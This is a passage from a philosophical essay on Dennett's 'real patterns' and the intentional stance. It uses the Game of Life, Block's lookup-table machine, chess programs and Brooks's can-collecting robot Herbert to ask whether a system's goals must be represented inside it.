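The bar code is very different from beliefs and desires, so Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, as an intermediate example. Life has a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off at the next tick. This single rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it can predict every future state perfectly.

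Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. Three cells in a row become three in a column and then a row again. A five-cell "glider" goes through a cycle of shapes and reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. An "eater" can destroy a glider that runs into it. Once we know about gliders and eaters, we can often predict what will happen without calculating individual cells, although stray debris could always spoil the prediction.

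A computer built from these parts could run any program, including one that plays chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about Life, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Somebody who saw it without explanation would probably not understand it. But an observer who guessed that the computer was playing chess, and learned which streams of gliders stood for which moves, could predict the next stream by working out the best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

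The observer who thinks about chess mainly saves work, though Dennett calls the saving compression. The rule and the starting position determine everything that follows, so together they make a complete and fairly compact record of the game. The observer doesn't have to work out each later step from them.

The example shows that a high-level pattern can be real even when nothing is hidden and the physics is fully known. We already have a complete physical theory of Life, so we can't dismiss talk of queens and checkmate as a stopgap for a missing theory. The example does much less to settle the dispute between mild and representational realists. The machine uses symbols for the pieces to choose its moves, so Fodor could accept the whole example.

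### Two interpretations of Ella

Jones and Brown also interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not on every detail, and each treats some of her behavior as noise. Over a long series of predictions, they are sometimes both right and sometimes both wrong. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither can find a pattern in these results that would help him improve his interpretation.

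In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and Brown turns out to be right. Dennett denies that this shows Brown understood her and Jones did not. Brown has also made wrong predictions, such as whether Ella would order steak or lobster, and attributed them to noise. If he could do that without cheating, Jones can do the same here, even though a suicide matters much more than a dinner order.

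Dennett grants that a closer look at Ella in her last moments would have favoured Brown, but says that anyone who looked that closely would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Brown and his rival had both accepted that they would sometimes be wrong, and that a detailed examination just before a mistake would often reveal that it was about to happen. Dennett concludes that two interpretations can differ substantially, and even predict different behaviour, without any deeper fact that makes one of them the correct account of what Ella really believes.

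Interpreters can't excuse every failure in this way. Dennett imagines one who insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, since she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and that she had this fantasy because of something else, and so on. An interpretation that needs more and more stories like this is wrong.

The argument depends on the two interpretations' predictive records remaining equally good indefinitely. Dennett says that further evidence might favor one interpretation in many cases, but needn't in all. He gives no example of a real person with two such interpretations, so the Ella example shows at most that this kind of indeterminacy is possible.

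Dennett doesn't discuss what happens when the two men's predictions are combined. If Jones and Brown each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they agree 82 per cent of the time and are right in about 99 per cent of those cases. Someone who listened to both would know when to be confident and could bet better than either. This supports Dennett's claim that both patterns are real, since each man has found something the other missed. But it also means that neither interpretation contains everything we could predict about Ella from the intentional stance. Dennett could answer that combining the predictions doesn't produce a third account of her mind, because it doesn't settle what she believes when Jones and Brown disagree.

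The mouse's case differs from Ella's because Brown's account of the mouse is right wherever Jones's is, and also on some trials where Jones's is wrong. We therefore don't have to choose between two equally accurate descriptions. The cases would be alike only if two accounts of the mouse's goals failed on different trials and remained equally accurate however long we watched.

### Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

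Dennett differs over cases like Ella's from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who also thought that beliefs are real because of a pattern in what people do. Davidson accepted that two interpretations of a person can be equally good, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Thirty-two degrees Fahrenheit is zero degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that temperature is unreal. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem look too easy. We can convert any Fahrenheit reading into Celsius, so both scales lead to the same prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but Jones and Brown made different predictions about what Ella would do.

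As Dennett describes him, Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. On this view, people who explain each other by beliefs and desires may seem successful because they all share the practice and encourage one another. Dennett replies that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart correctly shows where the rocks are. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but they have grown rich only by selling those patterns rather than betting on them.

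The reply works best when someone who doesn't believe in the pattern can check the predictions. A sceptic can count how often the mouse turns left. A prediction that Ella will be offended is harder to check, because we may have to interpret her again to find out whether she was.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better than everyday psychology's that we would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett called this a hunch. A description of every neuron would leave less unexplained, but it might be barely shorter than the bit map and far too laborious to use.

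Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this is unfair to Churchland. If matter is all that exists, there is no noise in the world, only in our descriptions of it, so someone who wants a complete account will regard noise as a defect, however convenient the description is. Champagne compares two text messages about a person's location. One says that she is sitting in a certain room, and the other lists the position and velocity of every particle in her body. The first is much shorter, but we could never recover her exact coordinates from it, whereas the second would let us work out roughly who and where she is.

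Champagne nevertheless sides with Dennett, because no science meets the standard he has set on Churchland's behalf. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws, which compress the positions of the planets enormously and leave out a great deal. A ban on noisy descriptions would also rule out neuroscience. This answers the objection that we should reject beliefs simply because they describe people imprecisely. Churchland could still be right if neuroscientists found a description that was both short and more accurate. Dennett admits that this could happen, but offers to discuss the odds with anyone who wants to bet on it.

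### Are there too many patterns?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett has no way to separate real patterns from bogus ones. We can take any data and any pattern of the same length, subtract the pattern, and call what remains noise, so every data set contains every pattern at some level of noise. Scientists make use of this freedom when they study one pattern in the data and treat the others as noise. For example, oceanographers describe the height of the sea with an ellipsoid that is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka, and a difference of twenty centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

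McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. He argues that every part of the data has a cause in the world, so any pattern we pick out is evidence of some cause. He mentions astronomers who ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight. Elizabeth Griffin later used those records to work out how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

If he is right, calling a goal a real pattern means almost nothing, since "wants cheese on Mondays and mustard on Tuesdays" would be a real pattern in any mouse. But we can split data in endless ways without saving any bits. If we describe a random frame as the bar code plus errors, about 450 dots will be wrong, and we will need 900 bits to correct them. Most frames contain no pattern by Dennett's criterion, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones. In any fixed code, fewer than one frame in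 a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the bit map.

McAllister also criticises the idea that real patterns are those that continue into new data. If a pattern has more noise in the new data than in the old, he says, we have only learned that our estimate of the noise was too low. In his view, any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary. But Dennett requires only that the predictor do better than chance, and that limit is not arbitrary. Somebody who bets on a pattern that matches only half of the new dots does no better than chance, even if he calls the failures noise.

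McAllister's criticism of compression is harder to answer. Suppose one cause produces a pattern in our data, and another pattern has no cause of its own. We can repeat the experiment with different background causes, arranged so that the second pattern gives the shorter description. The original cause still operates, but if we choose between the patterns by compression, we choose the wrong one.

This is a serious problem for someone who treats compression as a sign of separate causes. It is less of a problem for Dennett, who defines a pattern as a feature of a particular set of data and doesn't claim that each pattern has its own cause. But it does mean that we can't infer the structure of a mouse's brain from the shortest description of its turns. The brain might contain a representation of cheese whose influence on behaviour is too weak to notice among the other influences.

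### Stricter tests

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition in 2007, which McAllister quotes in full. They also require that a real pattern support predictions beyond the data in which we found it. They measure how much computation a description requires by its logical depth, which is roughly how long it takes to compute the data from their shortest description. This measure suits the Game of Life, where an observer mainly saves calculation. Finally, a pattern must be indispensable, meaning that it lets us predict something we couldn't predict from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

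McAllister objects that they limit predictors to physically possible devices, which assumes that we already know some physics and therefore something about which structures exist. His second objection, that their definition allows only one real pattern in each set of data, seems mistaken. Nobody can predict the difference between the two ends of the Panama Canal from the ellipsoid, so the local pattern is indispensable even though the ellipsoid is simpler. Jones's and Brown's patterns can both count as real for the same reason. Brown's predicts when the noise will come, which Jones's doesn't, and no simpler pattern can replace Jones's.

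The indispensability requirement excludes the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is. It also excludes the mouse's desire for the left side, if all we can predict from it is that the mouse turns left in the dark.

Ladyman adds in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life can mislead us, because gliders show up in only one kind of data. In science, a real object usually shows up in several. Some physicists accepted atoms only after quite different methods had given the same value for the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance. We could test for goals in a similar way. A mouse that wants cheese should do more than turn towards it in a maze. It might also press a lever for it or gnaw through a box to reach it.

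Ladyman also points out that well-established patterns have limits. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, but it holds only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly. By this standard, a mouse's pursuit of cheese in the light can be a real pattern even though it stops in the dark. But we need to know the limit in advance, since otherwise we could excuse any failure by moving it.

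In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse argued that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour. His alternative, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), is to ask how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can do the interpreting.

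Someone could claim that the molecules in a wall are playing chess by producing an enormous table that matches every state of the wall with a position on the board, but all the chess would be in the table. The chess computer in Life needs only a short, fixed key that lists which gliders stand for which moves. Millhouse's test also explains the problem with the story about the chocolates in foil, which is that the story makes the interpretation of Ella longer without revealing anything more about her.

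All these tests depend on the language we write the descriptions in. If a language has a short word for "cheese-seeker", a description of the mouse as one will be short. The length of a description differs by at most a fixed number of bits between any two general-purpose programming languages, because we can always add a program that translates one into the other. That difference hardly matters for billions of bits of data, but it could decide which description of 400 turns in a maze is shorter.

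### What the perceiver contributes

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, separates the facts about compression from the choices perceivers make. Whether a description fits the data, and how much it compresses them, are mathematical facts. But there are usually several good ways to compress the same data, and perceivers choose among them according to how much detail they can do without, how accurate they need to be and how much calculation they can manage.

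He illustrates the balance between simplicity and accuracy with the series 0110111001101110. To keep the arithmetic easy, he counts one bit for each digit in the repeated unit and one for each error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the unit and 10 for the errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits for the unit and 2 for the errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole series takes 16. The second description is the shortest of these three, but repeating "01101110" twice, which he doesn't list, reproduces the series exactly and takes only 8 bits.

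We can easily overlook a better description even of sixteen digits. Gładziejewski notes that no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest possible description. We can show that data contain a pattern by producing a short description, but failing to find one therefore doesn't prove that the data have no pattern. Likewise, failing to find a better account of an animal's goals doesn't prove that there is none.

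He argues that the brain compresses the signals from the senses, and that the objects we perceive are patterns in those signals. The choices involved don't make the patterns less real, because nobody can choose to find a pattern that the signals don't contain. But he accepts that this kind of realism has a limit, because a brain in a vat that received the same signals as ours would find the same patterns, including doors and tables, whatever was producing the signals.

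If goals are patterns in behaviour, they have the same limit. Dennett's argument makes a goal attribution objective in the sense that its predictive success doesn't depend on who is looking. It doesn't make the attribution the only correct one, and Dennett deliberately gives up that claim in the case of Ella. It also doesn't show that anything inside the system corresponds to the goal, since the robots Ruth and Sally fit the same pattern but run different programs.

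## Arguments that a goal must be represented inside the system

The same beliefs and desires predict the robots Ruth and Sally equally well, so a mild realist attributes the same goals to both. A representational realist would look at their programs first, because one program might contain nothing that stands for the outcome we say the robot wants.

One argument for internal representation is that goals often concern things that aren't present. Suppose a mouse runs to an empty corner where it found cheese yesterday. There is no cheese in the corner to cause the run, and the meal the mouse is after can't cause it either, since later events don't cause earlier ones. If cheese helps to explain the run, something in the mouse now must presumably stand for cheese. But yesterday's cheese could also have left the mouse with just a habit of running to that corner. Realists therefore have to explain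 what makes an inner state a representation of cheese and not just a trace that cheese left behind, and they give different answers.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor's answer in *Psychosemantics* (1987) sets the strictest requirement. On his theory, a mouse wants to get cheese only if its head contains a symbol that means *I get cheese*, and that symbol plays the role of a desire. He explained such roles using the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's metaphor of boxes. A symbol in the belief box serves as information about how things are, while the same symbol in the desire box makes the system try to bring about what it describes. The boxes stand for ways of using a symbol and needn't be places in the brain.

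The symbols must have reusable parts, as sentences have words, and they must act on one another through their physical form, as strings of characters do in a computer. They must also mean something definite. According to Fodor, a symbol means *cheese* if cheese causes it, and if anything else that causes it, such as a yellow sponge, does so only because cheese does. The sponge would stop causing the symbol if we broke the link between cheese and the symbol, but cheese would still cause it if we broke the sponge's link. That is why the mouse is mistaken when it sees a sponge and the symbol appears.

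A theorist like Fodor can explain why everyday psychology works but is never exact. As Dennett describes it, a clean process inside the head produces the pattern, and slips and distractions add noise, just as his program printed perfect bars and then spoiled some of the dots. To show another possibility, Dennett made some frames by first scattering black dots most thickly around five centres, with no edges anywhere. He then repeatedly placed a tiny window at random on the picture and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step in the process contained a bar.

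Dennett suspects that language similarly makes desires more specific. In *True Believers*, he imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" We often have to state a desire more exactly than we felt it, and then we treat the statement as a report of what we wanted all along. A mouse never has to put its desires into words, so on this view we have even less reason to expect that it wants precisely cheese, as opposed to food.

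The frames show that a clean pattern can come from a messy source, but not which kind of source a brain has. Some psychologists think the evidence now favours Fodor's view.

### The recent case for a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, defend the language of thought without claiming, as its supporters once did, that there is no alternative. They accept that minds may also use images, maps and networks of associations. What makes a representation language-like, in their view, is a cluster of six features:

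- It has separate parts. We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest alone, but in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- Its parts keep their identity in different roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to subjects.
- It can contain logical operators such as *not* and *or*.
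- The system can use it in automatic inferences.
- It can represent an abstract category, such as bottles, without any particular shape or colour.

A representation may lack some of these features and still count. The prediction is that they tend to occur together, and there would otherwise be little reason to expect this.

Much of the evidence concerns how people keep track of objects they see. People can follow a moving object while its colour and shape change, and even when they have forgotten both. They may remember what colour a book was but forget whether it was open, or the reverse. Sometimes they attach one object's features to another, which suggests that the brain represents features and objects separately. Infants who can't yet talk may forget an object's features and still keep track of the object.

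Other evidence comes from learning. In one experiment, people learned the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples. A wudsy might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of logical operators matched people's learning better than models that compared new objects with remembered ones. In another experiment, adults and young children looked for the odd shape in a group. A model that listed geometric properties matched their performance more closely than the neural networks of the time did, though Quilty-Dunn and colleagues grant that other networks might do better.

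The critics disagree about what this evidence establishes. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human thought is a poor fit for the predictions about separate parts, stable roles and logical operators. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, distinguishes the claim that thoughts have structure from the claim that thinking consists of computing with symbols. He opposes only the second and thinks Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the first. Fodor needed the second as well, because a structured state that never affects what the animal does can't be one of its goals.

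These experiments also provide little evidence about wanting, since a person can represent a cup as blue without wanting it. The findings make it more plausible that brains contain the kind of state Fodor described, but no experiment on vision could show his further claim that having a goal consists in having such a state.

### The queen that comes out early

*A Cure for the Common Code?* (Dennett, 1978) describes a program that seems to have a goal but contains no symbol for it. A designer of chess programs complained about a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Although the program represented many things explicitly, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from other calculations. For example, a program might bring its queen out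 early if it gave a high score to positions in which its pieces attack many squares, since a queen in the middle of the board attacks many.

Strictly speaking, the designer attributed to the chess program a belief about what it should do, but attributing a desire to get the queen out would predict the same moves. Dennett expected the beliefs and desires we attribute to people to be no more directly related to their brains than these are to the program.

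Fodor replied by distinguishing a system's rules from the data it applies them to. The rules can be explicit, but they don't all have to be. If a machine had to consult a written rule before doing anything, it would need another rule for consulting that one, and so on without end. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues likewise think the rules of inference are built into the mind's machinery. But the chess program calculates with the positions on the board, so it needs symbols for them. Fodor's slogan was "no intentional causation without explicit representation". If the program never consults the thought that its queen should come out, that thought doesn't cause its moves, so his theory doesn't require a symbol for it.

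This reply saves Fodor's theory but weakens the case that goals must be represented. Suppose that a mouse follows the built-in rule "turn to the side where the cheese is". It has to represent the side, but it needn't represent cheese as something to get, because the rule already makes it turn toward the cheese. By Fodor's own distinction, the goal can be implicit, and then a desire for cheese isn't among the causes of the turn. Fodor did say that his theory has to match everyday psychology only in the central cases, but a hungry animal's desire for food seems about as central as a case can be.

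In Dennett's example, a designer says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This remark doesn't prove that the program has that goal, because the designer may simply have found a memorable way to say that the queen tends to come out early. We could check by boxing the queen in behind its own pawns. If the program gave up something it usually scores highly in order to free the queen, we could predict more by assuming the goal than by knowing only the tendency. If it scored positions only by which squares were attacked, it would free the queen only when that raised its score.

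### States that learning has put to work

Dretske thought the inner state must have a meaning but need not be structured like a sentence. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he noted that a soprano singing meaningful words may shatter a glass with a high note, but the glass would have broken even if the words had meant nothing. Likewise, an inner state could mean *cheese on the left* and move a mouse's legs without its meaning playing any part in the movement. Dretske wanted to know how a state could cause movement because of what it means.

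His answer begins with a state that indicates some condition, as smoke indicates fire. Suppose a group of cells in the mouse becomes active only when there is cheese on the left. At first this activity has no particular effect on the legs. But the mouse sometimes turns left while the cells are active and finds cheese, and after enough repetitions the activity regularly produces a left turn. Learning has connected the cells to the legs *because* the cells indicate where the cheese is. Indicating the cheese is now their function, and since they can fail to perform it, they can also misrepresent.

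Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the sound, but the electrician's wiring explains why the button rings a bell instead of opening a garage. Dretske held that what a state means explains why the system is wired so that the state has the effects it does.

He treated desires differently. A desire for cheese is a state that makes cheese rewarding, so that getting cheese strengthens whatever the animal did to get it. The state counts as a desire for cheese because getting cheese trained the movements it helps to produce. It doesn't have to indicate or resemble cheese. This account requires both an internal state and a history of learning, so it excludes inborn reflexes, which the animal didn't learn.

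On Dretske's account, meaning depends on history, so an exact copy of the trained mouse, assembled this morning, would have cells with no meaning. Yet it would turn left just as the original does. If the movement is the same with or without the meaning, the meaning seems to have no effect. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, rejects this inference. He denies that a mental state's causal powers must depend only on the fine structure of the brain, or that meaning has no causal role just because the state could have had the same effects without it. Dretske could add that he was explaining why the original mouse has this wiring, and that the copy has it only because somebody copied the original.

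### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan also appeals to history, but she counts evolution as well as learning, and looks first at how the rest of the system uses a state. Her example in *Biosemantics* (1989) is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, sending other beavers diving for safety. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was near, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. On her account, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the response to do what evolution or learning preserved it to do.

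A desire also has a function, which is to bring about what is desired, even if it rarely succeeds. The function of sperm, similarly, is to reach an egg, though hardly any do. An animal could therefore have a quite definite goal in Millikan's sense and miss it nine times out of ten. A mild realist would have to show that the goal helped to predict something about the animal's behaviour other than success.

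Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), puts more weight on what the system can do. He says a system has a task function when it produces an outcome from a range of inputs and under a range of conditions, and does so partly because it produced that outcome before. Evolution may have favoured the outcome, for instance, or learning may have rewarded it. For Shea, an inner state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition, or mirrors its structure as a map does, and this helps explain how the system performs its task function. Candidates include neurons that track the value of a reward and channels in a neural network that track the position of a goal.

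Bennett's unity condition also required that a system reach one outcome by varied routes and have a history that made this more than a coincidence. Shea adds that the system must have internal states that carry useful information. A system without such states could still meet Bennett's condition, but on Shea's account it would represent nothing.

These theories don't always settle exactly what a state represents. Stich's frog, for example, flicks its tongue at a passing insect. On Millikan's theory, the frog's inner signal means that there is food, because flicking its tongue helped its ancestors only when they caught something nourishing. A theorist who starts from what the signal indicates could say that it means a small dark moving thing, because a pellet sets it off too. Representational realists can therefore agree that the frog has an inner representation but disagree about its content,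 so looking inside doesn't by itself remove the indeterminacy we find in behaviour.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* offers mild realists a reason to think that the inside of a system matters even when its behaviour is right. Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by typing. Its programmers have listed every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's remarks all make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything.

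Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour rule out intelligence. His example is Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block doesn't require every mind to work like ours, and he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but drew inferences by a different method.

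Block's subject is intelligence, but his example also bears on goals because he extends the machine to a robot that acts. If the robot's eyes delivered a series of dot pictures, like frames of a film, it could receive only finitely many different series in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. The robot could put the kettle on, discover there was no tea and go to the shop. We could predict this by assuming that it wants tea, just as well as we could predict Aunt Bertha's behaviour by assuming that she does. Yet the robot would only have looked up its recent inputs in a list and made the movement given next to them.

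*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the problem with his machine is what it says rather than how it works. Block considers the objection that the machine can't discuss this week's news, and answers that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, though he was intelligent. To defend the reply's view, one would have to find something that Aunt Bertha could say and the programmers couldn't have put on the list.

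Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) contains a similar case. A body looks and moves like a human's but has a radio in place of its brain. The radio sends everything the senses detect to a computer on Mars, which has an enormous list of what a typical person would do after any given history, and sends back the instructions. A mild realist could trace the behaviour of the puppets that Stich discussed to the goals of the Martians who controlled them, but that answer doesn't work here, because if we include the computer in the system, we find only the list.

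Dennett replied in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that nobody could build such a machine. If the human speaks thirty times in an hour and has only a thousand possible remarks to choose from each time, the list would need 10⁹⁰ branches, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that actually talks like Aunt Bertha must therefore work in a more compact way, probably by combining reusable parts.

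Whether the size of the list answers Block depends on what Dennett was claiming. In *True Believers*, he wrote that being reliably predictable through the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a believer. If this is a claim about what belief is, a machine that is merely conceivable can be a counterexample. If Dennett meant only that everything we actually meet with such behaviour will also have rich inner workings, the size of the list is a good answer. But a representational realist can agree with this second claim and add that the behaviour matters because it is evidence about those inner workings. Dennett could also amend his definition to exclude systems that rely on impossibly long lists, but the definition would then also depend on a system's inner workings.

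The reply fails altogether for small systems. The mouse in the maze needs a list of only four rows. Programmers have built tables that give the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and chess programs that consult these tables play such endings perfectly. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win will predict the results of such a program more accurately than those of any grandmaster. A context-bound policy operates in a limited range of situations, so a list could easily produce all of its behaviour.

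Even then, the contents of the list matter. A table that gave only the next move would contain nothing about winning. Some chess tables record the number of moves to checkmate, and a program can use them by choosing the move that brings checkmate closest. That number carries information about the distance to the goal and helps explain how the program gets there, so it may well count as a representation on Shea's account.

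### Can a pattern cause anything?

We ordinarily say that the mouse runs *because* it wants cheese. Fodor and Dretske can take this literally, since both identify the desire with a state that helps move the mouse's legs. Mild realists have more trouble, because a pattern in the mouse's runs can hardly cause the runs that make it up. Eronen notes in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* that Dennett accepted in 1987 that beliefs don't cause behaviour, and that many readers concluded he didn't think beliefs were real.

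By 1991 Dennett had changed his position. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, he imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. In New York, the sign would make people believe they could eat for free more reliably than it would in Tokyo. We can better predict how big a crowd it will draw by considering what passers-by will take it to mean than by studying the colour of the lettering. Dennett says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has "ipso facto discovered a causal power".

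Prediction alone doesn't establish causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Dennett mentions that we can test for a causal power by varying the supposed cause, but he doesn't say which theory of causation he has in mind. Eronen supplies one from the philosopher James Woodward. On this theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while we hold fixed everything that isn't on the path from X to Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. If we push the barometer's needle down by hand, the weather stays the same, so the needle doesn't cause storms.

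Beliefs seem to pass this test. Jim wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, so he goes there. If we persuade him that it has run out, he will probably go to the cafeteria instead. Psychologists studying memory intervene on beliefs in much the same way. In Eronen's example, people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, are later told that the hat was red, and then report a red hat.

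One objection is that we can't change Jim's belief while holding his brain fixed, since a different belief requires a difference in the brain. Eronen therefore drops the requirement to hold fixed whatever the belief non-causally depends on. He argues that scientists already do this, because otherwise a newspaper's editorial policy could influence voters only if it were identical to some lower-level physical variable. Michael Baumgartner objected that this change makes beliefs causes by stipulation. Eronen replies that many different brain states may correspond to one belief. A particular cell may affect where Jim goes only when many other cells are in just the right state, whereas his belief about the coffee affects it much more dependably. We have to find out whether a system has any such dependable high-level causes.

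Eronen's account requires more than a pattern in behaviour, though it doesn't require a sentence in the head. When we tell Jim that the coffee has run out, we change something about him before he walks to the cafeteria. Eronen accepts that he is departing from Dennett here. He says that if only the behavioural patterns existed, there would be no beliefs to cause anything.

The test doesn't separate Aunt Bertha from the robot with the list, because the robot would also go to the shop if we told it that there was no tea. Eronen discusses simpler machines. He argues that we have no clear idea of what intervening on a thermostat's "belief" would be, although holding a match to its sensor seems clear enough. For chess computers, he prefers to ask whether we could detect the supposed belief in several independent ways, and he doubts it. That may exclude some machines, but a robot that passed for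 Aunt Bertha in every situation would give us as many ways to detect its beliefs as she does.

For goals, the corresponding intervention is to change how much the animal wants the outcome without changing its other beliefs and desires. Outcome devaluation is an attempt to do this.

### What is inside the mouse

Suppose we could look inside the mouse that goes to the cheese when the maze is lit and turns left when it is dark. One group of cells is active when the mouse sees cheese on the left and makes it turn left. Another is active when it sees cheese on the right and makes it turn right. A third is active whenever it is dark and makes the mouse turn left. Suppose also that the mouse learned these responses in the maze. In the dark it happened to try the left arm first, found cheese there half the time and kept turning left.

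Fodor would not yet say the mouse wants cheese, even in the light. The first two groups of cells may carry information about where the cheese is, but he would ask whether they contain a reusable symbol for cheese, and whether any symbol functions as a desire. If both mechanisms used a symbol that meant *I get cheese*, the mouse would want cheese in the dark as well. If only the light mechanism did, the desire would play no part in the mouse's left turns in the dark.

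Learning connected the first two groups to the legs because of what they indicate, so Dretske would say that they represent the position of the cheese. The third group indicates only darkness. But cheese rewarded the left turns in the dark too, so the state that makes cheese rewarding helps to explain both habits. On his account, the mouse always wants cheese, but in the dark it has no information about where the cheese is. If the left turn were an inborn reflex, he would not explain it by a desire.

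On Millikan's account, an inborn left turn could have a purpose, but we would have to know why evolution preserved the turn to say what that purpose is. If turning left in the dark had often led the mouse's ancestors to food, the turn would be for finding food, however often it failed in this maze. If it had led them to shelter, it would be for reaching shelter, and any cheese the mouse found would be luck. In the mouse that learned to turn left because it was rewarded with cheese, the turn is for getting cheese, although it succeeds only half the time.

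On Shea's account, there is a modest case that the light mechanism has a task function, since it reaches the cheese from two starting points and learning has rewarded it for doing so. The dark mechanism makes only one movement in response to one input, not a range of inputs, so taken separately it probably has no task function and represents nothing. But if we treat the whole mouse as the system, it reaches the cheese in the light and, half the time, in the dark, and the left turn contributes to that. So Shea's conditions give different results depending on whether we apply them to the mouse or to its parts.

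## Arguments about systems made of context-bound policies

When we opened up the mouse, we found one mechanism that finds cheese in the light and another that turns left in the dark. Whether the mouse as a whole has a goal depends partly on how these mechanisms fit together, which varies a good deal among patchwork systems.

A system's policies may jointly serve one outcome, as when a robot's separate reflexes combine to bring back a drinks can. They may serve different outcomes in different contexts, as the mouse's do if its light mechanism gets it food and its dark mechanism gets it to shelter on the left. Or they may serve no outcome, as with a mouse that turns left in the dark, turns right when a bell rings, walks in circles when the floor is damp, and gains nothing by any of it. We can predict everything this last mouse does from a list of its habits, and attributing a goal to it would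 not make the list shorter.

### A robot that collects cans

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots whose policies jointly served one outcome. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990) describes robots made of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. His group improved a robot by adding a layer and leaving the existing ones unchanged. If two layers sent conflicting commands, one could briefly block or replace the other's message.

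One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drinks cans from people's desks. Connell (1989) reports that more than forty independent behaviours, spread over 24 processors, controlled the robot. According to Brooks, Herbert's modules didn't communicate with one another inside the machine. Each received signals from sensors and sent commands to a network that selected which commands reached the motors.

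To pick up a can, Herbert used a laser system that found a can-shaped object and drove the robot until its arm was in front of it. The laser system sent the arm no signal that it had found a can. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and began searching when the wheels stopped turning. Sensors on the arm located the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the arm pulled back once the hand had grasped something. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would take it as if it had found the can itself.

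Connell writes that the robot Herbert's "only goal" was to collect and return empty cans. Brooks says more cautiously that *seemingly* goal-directed behaviour emerged from simpler behaviours that weren't directed at goals. In a later remark quoted in the historical survey *Intelligence without Representation*, he allowed robots partial models of the world but rejected explicit representations of goals. By Fodor's standard, then, Herbert didn't want cans. A mild realist would ask how well the description "it wants cans" predicted Herbert's behaviour.

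Assuming that Herbert wanted to collect cans probably predicted its behavior quite well for someone who worked in the office. A can left on a cluttered desk was likely to disappear, and Herbert would accept one from a visitor. But Brooks's description also lets us predict where Herbert should go wrong. Its hand should close on a stapler as readily as on a can, and if we held its wheels still in an empty corridor, its arm should start searching for a can that isn't there. We could say that Herbert mistook the stapler for a can, which is a reasonable mistake for a robot with such simple sensors. But we would have to add this explanation after each such grasp, when we could have predicted the grasp from the rule about the infrared beam.

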